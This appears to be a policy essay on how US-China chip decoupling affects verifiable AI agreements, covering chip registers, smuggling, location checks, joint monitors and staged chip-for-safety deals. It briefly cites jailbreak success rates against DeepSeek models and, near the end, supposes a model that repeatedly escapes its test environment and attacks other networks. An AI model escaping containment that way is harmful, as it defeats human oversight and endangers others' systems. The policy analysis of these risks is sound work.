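Verification would begin with each government's list of its chips. When Nvidia supplied nearly all of the Chinese market, Washington could have compared China's list with Nvidia's sales records. That comparison would now miss about two-thirds of the new chips. The foreign companies that service Chinese chipmaking machines still have some idea of what the factories can produce. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act would require these companies to get American permission for some of that work. As a result, there may soon be fewer foreign engineers inside those factories.

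A register of chips works best when only a few companies make them. Epoch AI lists Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba among the Chinese designers that are increasing production alongside Huawei. Each company would have to give its chips identifiers that foreign inspectors could check, and Washington would have to be confident that no factory was making extra chips without identifiers.

Inspectors could count Huawei chips in a data centre as easily as Nvidia chips, but would find it harder to work out what the chips had computed. A chip signs certificates of its work with a secret key, which its manufacturer usually installs. American inspectors have no more reason to trust Huawei's keys than Chinese inspectors have to trust Nvidia's.

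If a model was trained on Huawei chips, repeating part of the training run in a neutral data centre would require Huawei machines there, because different chips round and add numbers differently. Kimpson's current sensor would have to be retrained on recordings from Huawei chips. Those recordings would probably be made in China, where an operator could tamper with them.

The two governments would also need a common unit of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei could make in 2028 would equal about 1 million H100s measured by computing speed, or 2.8 million measured by memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory). Computing speed usually matters more for a large training run, while memory bandwidth often matters more when a model is producing answers, which takes up much of reinforcement learning.

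Any such conversion would change as software improves. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's when it could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. The same chips could do much more in a few years. If better software raised their utilisation from 25% to 40%, they would do 60% more work, with no new machines for inspectors to see.

### How much an undercount could hide

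Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. Each Huawei chip is therefore worth about 0.59 of an H100. Suppose the inspectors' count could be 20% too low (a figure chosen for illustration) and China gathered all the uncounted chips in one place. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a 100-day run of

1,500,000 × 0.2 × 0.59 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.1 × 10^26 operations.

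They could reach 10^27, the ceiling in two of the proposed agreements, in under six months. The table shows how the result depends on the inputs.

| Output and error | Uncounted chips | Equivalent in H100s | Largest 100-day run (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million chips worth 0.4 of an H100 each, 20% error | 200,000 | 80,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 1.5 million chips worth 0.59 each, 20% error | 300,000 | 177,000 | 6.1 × 10^26 |
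| The same, at 25% utilisation | 300,000 | 177,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Inspectors count 800,000 chips when there are 1.5 million | 700,000 | 413,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

The last row is plausible, because published estimates differ by about that much. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, and The Decoder reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000. But CFR, an American think tank, treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate.

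Part of the confusion arises because some sources count chips and others count dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, puts Huawei's planned output for 2026 at up to 1.6 million dies. Huawei's main AI chips contain two dies each, so the plan amounts to only about 800,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million. The plan also predates that estimate, and Huawei may have raised its target since.

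These are outsiders' estimates, and intelligence agencies or inspectors with access to factories should do better. But an error in the same direction every year would add up, and a government could keep the hidden chips for several years.

China would have a bigger counting problem than the US because American chip output is much larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s. A 1% error in counting that would hide the equivalent of 230,000 H100s, which is more than a 20% error in counting Huawei's output would hide. Nvidia's output is easier to estimate because Nvidia publishes its revenue and most of its chips go to a few well-known companies. But China would still need a much more accurate count of American chips than the US would need of Chinese ones.

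### Smuggled chips and rented compute

Neither government knows how many American chips China already has. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching China without permission but says the volume is unknown. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate on 3 December.

A single American indictment involves $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers. If the servers cost $40,000 per chip, they held about 60,000 chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

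Smugglers also bring in parts, which makes it harder to separate foreign chips from Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain memory smuggled that year, and that another 430,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 ban or smuggled in 2025. Customs officers looking for complete Nvidia servers would miss this memory.

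Rented compute is also easy to miss, because a chip in Malaysia would appear on Malaysia's list, if Malaysia kept one, even while a Chinese laboratory was using it to train a model. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in such countries, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The November rule should help Washington count the larger rentals. It requires data centres to get a licence if they supply Chinese customers with compute above a threshold. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

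An AI agreement would need similar records, but they would have to cover customers from both countries and be visible to both governments. The third countries that host the chips would also have to cooperate. Rentals below the threshold could still add up, since a laboratory can spread reinforcement learning over many small sites.

### How China came to suspect tracking features

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported AI chips are. In the most ambitious version, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies using its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply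 to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key.

Two months later, Chinese officials cited such proposals against Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned the company over the H20, a chip Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell in China again. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says the regulator asked for explanations and supporting documents under laws on network security, data security and personal information.

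The Chinese regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentions American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. It adds that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It does not describe any flaw that Chinese engineers had found in the H20.

A proposal to put trackers in future chips does not show that an existing chip has one. Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, because it was promoting Chinese ones. Still, the worry was reasonable, because Nvidia must obey American law and members of Congress were openly discussing what the law should require of its chips.

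Nvidia's fullest reply was a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its chips had any of these features and argued that they never should. It compared such features to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip would have let the government read the messages it encrypted, and researchers soon found flaws in its design. Nvidia said that a built-in off switch would likewise help hackers. It distinguished such hardware from optional software that customers knowingly use to monitor their own machines.

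Nvidia's position has since become harder to explain to a Chinese regulator. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require newer cloud providers outside the US to run its monitoring software, which had been optional for them. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the servers and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. It does not switch chips off. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

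### Whether American law requires location checks

No American law required location checks on exported chips as of 4 December 2026, but one may soon. Congressional leaders plan to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the three measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress still has to pass the bill and the president has to sign it.

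An amendment text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require some mechanism that shows whether exported chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from companies, or timed signals, so the Act would not necessarily put a tracker in every chip.

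The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

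A compulsory location feature may be feasible but still unsafe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that it could give hackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Both governments would share that concern if an AI agreement required the feature.

### Could export control tools serve a treaty?

A treaty register could reuse some of this work, including the chip identities and the network of servers that time replies. If Nvidia and the Commerce Department spent several years running such a system against smugglers trying to beat it, they would learn which parts fail. Without that experience, treaty negotiators would have to start with laboratory demonstrations.

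The two systems have different purposes, however. Under export controls, a restricted chip in China is a violation, so its Chinese owner has a strong reason to disable the tracking. Under a treaty, China would declare the chip and let inspectors confirm its location. The same tracking signal would help the owner prove compliance, but only if the owner trusted Washington not to use it to prosecute the seller.

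The precision of the location checks also suits export controls better. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's view that the checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but an inspector could not use it to determine which building in Shanghai held the chip, let alone what the chip was computing.

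CSET favours timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and thinks the cost would be manageable. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have an independent organisation run the servers, certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the chip rules. China would hardly regard such an organisation as independent, so a treaty would need an operator that both governments chose.

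Inspections would need to change as well. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes that the version of the Act passed by a House committee calls for "periodic" audits, which a data centre might see coming. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, rely on surprise, though the Commerce Department could still choose random visits under that wording.

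The biggest obstacle is how China would see the system. If China first encounters location checks as a way to deny it chips, it will probably distrust them in a treaty, even if the engineering is identical. The United States could reduce this distrust by publishing the design, leaving out any ability to shut chips down, and letting Chinese engineers take samples apart. These steps would still not extend the checks to Huawei's chips. Location checks on American chips could help count the chips China smuggles or rents, but a treaty would need another method for the chips China makes.

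### Why separate hardware might help

The United States and the Soviet Union verified the INF Treaty even though each country built its own missiles and neither had ever relied on the other's sales records. The treaty let American inspectors watch the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of a plant in Utah.

China could find inspections easier to accept once its data centres used Chinese chips. Chinese officials have to worry that Nvidia hardware might send information to Washington, whatever the inspectors agree to. Switching to Huawei hardware would let them concentrate on what the inspectors see, because they know what that hardware can disclose.

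Separate hardware would also remove the fear of a foreign off switch. If American companies made all the chips that enforced an agreement, Washington could halt Chinese AI in a crisis. If each country made its own chips, neither could switch off the other's, and an agreement enforced in hardware might be easier to sign. But Washington would then worry that Huawei had built its chips to bypass the agreement.

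Weaker chips also make a secret site easier to find. China would need about 490,000 of Huawei's current chips to complete 10^27 operations in 100 days, compared with 290,000 H100s. More chips need larger buildings and probably more electricity, which satellites and power records could reveal.

China makes its advanced chips in only a few factories, so inspectors might be able to count them there. But counting wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into dies to make chips, would not be enough. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines could process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to get millions of dies a month. SMIC could use the rest for phone chips or uncounted AI chips. The number of working dies per wafer also varies, and SMIC would probably treat it as a trade secret.

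A better place to count is where workers join the dies to their memory and package them as finished chips, but the records there would still be hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that Huawei's chips take about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. At 1.5 million chips a year, about a million would be unfinished at any time, and inspectors would have to make sure none disappeared.

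Memory factories are another possible checkpoint, but for now a poor one. According to Epoch AI's figures, only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the total will use a different, slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, a larger share of Huawei's output should depend on Chinese memory factories, so further decoupling would in this respect make the chips easier to count.

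Inspectors may have more sites to watch, because Huawei is building its own chip factories, according to SemiAnalysis. Beijing would also hesitate to admit Americans to any of them, because inspectors would learn which companies supply the machines and spare parts, and the Commerce Department could add those companies to the Entity List. Soviet missile factories did not face that risk, because Washington was not trying to cut off their suppliers. Chips are also much easier to smuggle out of a factory than missiles.

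### Devices that both sides could trust

Neither government would fully trust the other's chips, so an agreement would probably have to rely on equipment outside the chips, such as fibre-optic taps and power sensors. Decoupling affects this equipment less than it affects certificates from the chips, because the equipment does not need keys from Nvidia or Huawei. It would still need adjusting to different hardware.

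Engineers from both countries could build the devices together, using older chips with transistors large enough to examine easily. They could make many identical copies and let each side choose some at random to dismantle. Suppose the host had tampered with five of 40 devices and the inspectors took 20 apart. If the inspectors could recognise tampering when they saw it, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the host had tampered with only one device, their chance of finding it would fall to 50%, so an agreement should not depend on any single device.

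Britain and Norway tried something similar for nuclear disarmament when they jointly developed a radiation detector meant to confirm a warhead's identity without disclosing its design. But they are allies and could exchange engineers freely. For a US–China AI project, the Commerce Department might have to exempt the engineers' work from its Entity List rules.

Huawei's machines may be easier to monitor in one way. Huawei links chips in different racks by optical fibre, while Nvidia connects the 72 chips in its standard rack with copper, so a fibre tap could record more of the traffic between Huawei's chips. But Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, each able to send about a terabyte per second, so a device that hashed all that traffic would have to process about eight million gigabytes every second. Monitoring the cables leaving the building or sampling the internal traffic would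 be more practical.

In a mirrored system, each government would attach its own monitor to the same cable and compare the results, so each could rely on equipment it had built itself. The same approach could work for checking a chip's location, with American and Chinese servers both timing its replies. Mirroring would cost about twice as much as a single system, and a government that wanted to delay an inspection or make an accusation could falsify its own readings. The two sides would need a way to settle disagreements, perhaps a sealed third recording.

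Mirroring could extend to test equipment, with each side receiving samples of the other's chips to learn how fast they are and what normal work on them looks like. Current American policy complicates this in both directions. Washington does not let China buy Nvidia's best chips, and the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. But the US could exempt a few hundred chips kept in a guarded laboratory, which would add almost nothing to either country's AI industry.

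Inspectors from a third country could reassure a host worried about its rival's spies. Choosing the country would be hard. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan know the most about making chips, but Beijing associates them with American export controls. Singapore and Malaysia have large data centres and good relations with both sides, though Washington has just named them as likely routes for smuggling. A mixed team might be acceptable to both governments. Its members would still need training on Chinese hardware, which only Chinese companies could provide.

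### The limits set by published models

All these methods monitor chips, but anyone can run or modify a published model with very few chips. In 100 days, about 50 of Huawei's 2026 chips could reach the draft superintelligence treaty's limit on further training. No register or satellite would reliably find 50 chips, and jointly built monitors would cover only the data centres where inspectors had installed them. The person modifying the model could also be outside China and the United States.

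Verification would therefore have to detect a forbidden model before its developer published it. A fibre tap could record that a model-sized file had left a data centre, but it could not reverse the transfer. If the training run were legal and the danger came from what thousands of users later added, inspectors might find no violation at the original site.

A ceiling on training runs could still limit how capable published models are. Strict rules on publication would go further, but China has more to lose from them than the United States does, because Chinese companies have won foreign users largely by giving their models away.

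Published models make one part of verification easier. A developer that has released its weights has no reason to fear that an inspector will steal them, so both governments could test the model and check whether the declared training run produced it. This would work for many of the leading Chinese models today, but not for a model that a government was training in secret.

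## Which agreements are possible at which degree of separation

The United States and China could exchange safety-testing methods, or promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, without trading chips. Offering China chips in exchange for safety commitments works only while China still needs American chips. Verified limits on frontier development don't require trade in chips, but each government would have to open its data centres to the other.

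| Package | What each side gives and gets | Trust needed | Leverage needed | Shared technology needed | Effect of a new trade restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange of test methods | Both give know-how and get safer models abroad | Little, if each keeps back its most sensitive methods | None | None, but experts must be able to meet | Could delay meetings or exclude a sanctioned laboratory |
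| Joint action against misuse | Both give warnings and tighter control of dangerous models, and get fewer attacks | Some, because a warning can expose an intelligence source | Little | None | Companies that fear sanctions would report less |
| Declared prohibitions | Both give up things they mostly don't want to do, and get some reassurance | A lot, because neither can check | None | None | Very little |
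| Chips for safety | The US gives chips and gets safety commitments from China | Some, if deliveries come in stages | A lot | China must still want American chips | Could end the deal |
| Verified mutual limits | Both give up speed and secrecy, and get more time for safety work | Little in the rival, a lot in the monitors | Some, if either side would rather race | Monitors that work on both countries' chips | Could end the deal if it left China far below the limit |

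### Exchanging test methods

Officials could share how they look for dangers in AI models without sharing what they find. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses. The countries could also compare how they run wet-lab proxy studies, in which people with different levels of skill try a harmless laboratory task with a model's help. The results indicate how much the model would help someone make a real weapon. Each side would keep its exact methods of attack and its biological knowledge to itself, and neither would discuss anything that required access to a model's inner workings.

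The US would gain because Chinese models are easier to misuse. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which standard techniques for bypassing safety controls got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. China would gain experience with methods that American allies already share. It is less clear how much China could teach in return, though it has begun testing models for risks itself. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of frontier risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

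The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and asks both countries to publish their latest research on keeping models under control. It argues that the US might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models downloaded worldwide. Knight and Singer's version is easier to start with, since some training methods that make a model safer also make it a better product.

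Decoupling threatens this exchange mainly by keeping people apart. Knight and Singer want to include researchers close to government but outside it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, and suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could help when relations are poor. Sanctions on one of the association's members would therefore harm the exchange more than another chip rule would. If the exchange went well, the two governments could use it to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends.

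### Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors

Treasury Secretary Bessent's protocol on non-state actors is the main American proposal for joint action against AI misuse. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) observes that the protocol shifts discussion from military rivalry to a threat both governments can acknowledge, such as criminals disrupting the world's financial system.

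Neither government has published terms. Under a plausible agreement, each would make its developers protect their model weights, turn away suspicious customers and report attempted attacks, and the two governments would warn each other about dangerous groups. Washington has suggested a looser arrangement, asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

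A rule that simply kept powerful models from non-state actors would restrict China more than the US, because leading Chinese developers publish their models. A fairer rule would require developers to test models before release and hold back only those that could do serious harm. A student essay in China Focus proposes testing for three forbidden abilities: improving itself without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its Chinese counterpart would define these abilities together.

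The technology analyst Paul Triolo has proposed a broader "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote his proposal, think it is too much to hope for in the next phase of talks.

Agreements on biosecurity and use by third parties look manageable, because both governments would be acting against somebody else. Including model theft would bring in the dispute over copied American models, and a new round of sanctions could then stall talks on every item. The negotiators would probably get further by leaving model theft out.

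### Declared prohibitions

RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) proposes turning the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons into a written pledge, verified as rigorously as the superpowers once counted warheads. Writing the pledge would be easy, but verifying it would be harder than counting warheads because a government could change the software in a launch system an hour after inspectors left. Insisting on verification could therefore turn one of the easiest agreements into one of the hardest. The pledge could instead list the steps in a launch that a person must carry out, so that both governments at least meant the same thing by human control.

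Bessent says the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to ban AI from starting major military operations on its own, but such a ban would need to be defined more precisely. For example, an air defence system may have only seconds to respond to a missile, and its response could start a larger battle. Armed forces also have more reason to want AI in such systems than in nuclear command. RealClearWire proposes leaving red lines for AI in battle management until after the nuclear pledge.

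The other leading candidate is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed it to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 as an example of a narrow agreement governments could start with, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month earlier, Lewis had called such proposals "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026).

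There are good reasons to doubt that a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add much. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids these weapons, however a country makes them. The US and China both belong to the convention, which has no inspectors. Terrorists would not sign a new treaty. The ban would be more useful if it also obliged governments to stop other people from using AI to make these weapons, which would make it part of the joint action against misuse.

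Trade restrictions would hardly affect these promises, because keeping them requires no meetings, licences or equipment. For the same reason, either government could break a promise without the other government noticing.

### A staged exchange of chips for safety

The writer Sebastian Mallaby would scrap American chip controls in return for a joint strategy against misuse. Releasing the chips in stages would be less risky than lifting the controls all at once. Washington has already offered a deal on chips without asking for safety commitments. As of May 2026, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. It asked for a share of the revenue and for the chips to pass through the US for testing.

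The schedule is invented. Each stage lasts about six months, and China receives the chips only after passing the check.

| Stage | What China does | Check before delivery | H200s released | Running total | Largest 100-day run on these chips (operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lists the data centres that will hold the chips | A joint team visits the sites | 75,000 | 75,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
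| 2 | Has the buyers test their best models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and share the results | The team repeats some of the tests and counts the first chips | 150,000 | 225,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | Accepts a ceiling of 10^27 operations per training run at these sites | Inspectors compare a sample of computing records with the operators' declarations | 225,000 | 450,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
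| 4 | Extends the ceiling to all its large data centres, including those with Huawei chips | Inspectors visit a random selection | 300,000 | 750,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 |

The last column assumes that an H200 computes as fast as an H100 and achieves 40% utilisation. The ceiling has to come before the third delivery, because that delivery takes the total past the 290,000 chips needed for a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days.

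The agreement would also need penalties in proportion to the breach:

- If China missed a deadline, Washington would hold the next delivery until China caught up.
- If chips were missing or an operator refused a visit, deliveries would stop and Nvidia would suspend repairs and software updates at that site.
- If China broke the ceiling, the deal would end and Washington would refuse further licences. It could not get the delivered chips back.
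- If Washington withheld chips after China had passed a check, or used the site lists to choose targets for sanctions, China could suspend its latest commitment and keep the chips.

The main American objection is that the deal would strengthen a rival. Tarun Chhabra led the American team in Geneva and later joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony, he called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap in AI (Chhabra, 2025). Fudan University quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying it would be "dumb" to sell such technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

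Supporters can reply that staging limits the loss if China cheats. Suppose each check catches cheating 80% of the time and China starts cheating after the first delivery. It receives each later batch only if every check up to then has failed, so on average it gets

0.2 × 150,000 + 0.2² × 225,000 + 0.2³ × 300,000 = 41,400 more chips.

If Washington had delivered everything at the start, China would have all 675,000 chips. If the checks work only half the time, the average rises to about 169,000. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, but inspectors who miss a violation once may keep missing it. If every later check failed whenever the first one did, China would get 135,000 chips on average.

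Staging does not resolve Chhabra's objection if China keeps its word, because China would then legally receive 750,000 H200s, with a combined computing speed about 85% that of Huawei's expected 2026 output. The ceiling would stop Chinese companies from using the H200s for the largest training runs, but not for serving customers, reinforcement learning or military analysis. Washington should therefore accept the deal only if it thinks the safety commitments are worth letting China use the chips for those purposes.

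After the last delivery, China would also have less reason to keep complying, so Washington would need something more to withhold, such as a yearly allowance of newer chips.

Beijing may not want the deal. According to Fudan University, China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, and the American testing requirement has raised fears of tampering. But the university expects chip talks to proceed in phases rather than produce one general relaxation, so the staged format could suit Beijing if the conditions were more equal. Washington could drop the revenue share, let Chinese engineers watch the testing, and make American developers run the same tests on their own models.

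The last change would address a Chinese demand that the US first prove that any rules are equally effective against American companies. The demand appeared in a post that the state broadcaster CCTV published before the September talks. The Center for American Progress says the post was widely viewed as setting out Beijing's conditions.

A new trade restriction could undo the exchange even if every delivery arrived on time. If Washington cut off rented compute between two stages of the deal, as it did in November 2026, China might have less compute than before the deal began. The terms would have to state which restrictions count as an American breach. Delay would also weaken the deal, because 750,000 H200s will matter less to China in 2028 if Huawei's output keeps growing.

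### Mutual limits on frontier development

In *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025), Brundage and Werner called for an "AI deal" between Trump and China. Washington would reassure Beijing that it did not intend to undermine the Communist Party's authority. Both countries would adopt guardrails against catastrophic harm and would probably verify compliance by tracking compute. Brundage and Werner expect China to develop very powerful AI despite chip controls, which they think can only delay it. They do not say how large a training run the deal would allow.

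Cooperation could begin with an exercise modelled on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to compare methods for checking limits on the size of tests. For AI, each side's engineers could monitor one harmless training run in the other country, on Nvidia chips in the US and Huawei chips in China. This would show whether the monitors worked on both kinds of hardware, and it would be possible even if the two countries' chip supplies were completely separate.

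Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed three more specific steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would continue to train models but would spend longer on safety. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators.

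This offer would require China to admit evaluators to its laboratories and slow down alongside American companies. In return, China would get a slower rival and probably earlier warning of American accidents. But *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes two limits on the offer. American companies would slow down by no more than their lead over China, and the US would sell China neither AI chips nor the machines to make them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again combined safety coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls".

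China would therefore have to agree to stay behind, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. It may also distrust the offer. Fudan University researchers interpreted an earlier essay by Amodei as a plan for an American-led coalition with tighter chip controls. Shultz, a critic of Amodei, argues that such proposals worsen tensions with the country whose cooperation the US most needs.

Amodei still has a reason to want China's agreement. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. If the American lead is eight months, as McGuire estimates, the US could spend eight months on this work without falling behind. The other four to sixteen months would depend on China slowing down too.

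In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would be a convincing signal because the US would sacrifice a lot by pausing. It would also use up the US lead, and negotiations could easily last longer than eight months.

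OpenAI's leaders have endorsed a slowdown in more general terms. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that managing AI's ability to improve itself should include "coordinating to slow down future development as needed", according to the Center for American Progress. His wording leaves open what would trigger the slowdown and what China would have to do. Pachocki also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask the government to slow development yet.

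The strictest proposal, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in AI until developers could make them safely. Both countries could keep using current AI, but the US would have to give up the chance to get further ahead.

Agreeing on what would trigger a slowdown in development may be the best place to start. CCTV's other condition was that the talks distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress suggests accepting this condition, defining a "genuine security threat" narrowly, and then setting up a working group on how to slow development if such a threat appeared. One example might be a model that repeatedly escaped its test environment and attacked other networks.

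Each government can currently cite the other as a reason not to act. On 8 September 2026 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Beijing, if the CCTV post reflects its view, wants American companies restricted first. The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has largely met this condition, since it has already restricted the release of Anthropic and OpenAI models. But the Trump administration keeps its rules for reviewing models secret, so Chinese officials cannot tell how strict they are. Publishing the rules would be a much smaller concession for Washington than a pause.

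### China's preference for the United Nations

China does not want the AI Dialogue to become the main forum where governments make AI rules. On 28 September 2026, days after the presidents endorsed the dialogue, a reporter asked whether China had moved towards the American model of governance. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry replied that the United Nations should be the "main channel", though China was willing to talk to the US directly, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

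Beijing has also created the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. At the organization's launch, Xi promoted openness, which many took to mean models that anyone can download. Some experts took his call for human control of AI as a hint that China might restrict open models that proved dangerous.

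The UN would suit some of the five packages better than others. In 2004 the Security Council required every country to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Washington and Beijing each have a veto, so it could pass a similar resolution on dangerous AI models only if they agreed on the text. Declared prohibitions would also carry more weight if other nuclear powers joined them. Beijing would probably find it harder to walk out of a UN process over a chip rule than to cancel a meeting with Bessent.

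Test methods are a poor fit for a global forum, because officials would share less with 190 other governments in the room. Chip deliveries depend on American licences, so Washington would have to negotiate them itself. The United States and China could begin limiting frontier development between themselves, but they would eventually need other countries to take part. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have to help track chipmaking equipment and chips, and Malaysia would have to let inspectors into data centres that Chinese companies use.

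MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the bilateral talks separate from both China's organisation and the American-led coalition on AI rules suggested at the G7. That would protect the talks from an argument over who should lead. But if both projects went ahead, the two countries could end up with separate safety standards as well as separate chips, and a Malaysian data centre serving customers from both countries might have to satisfy two sets of inspectors.
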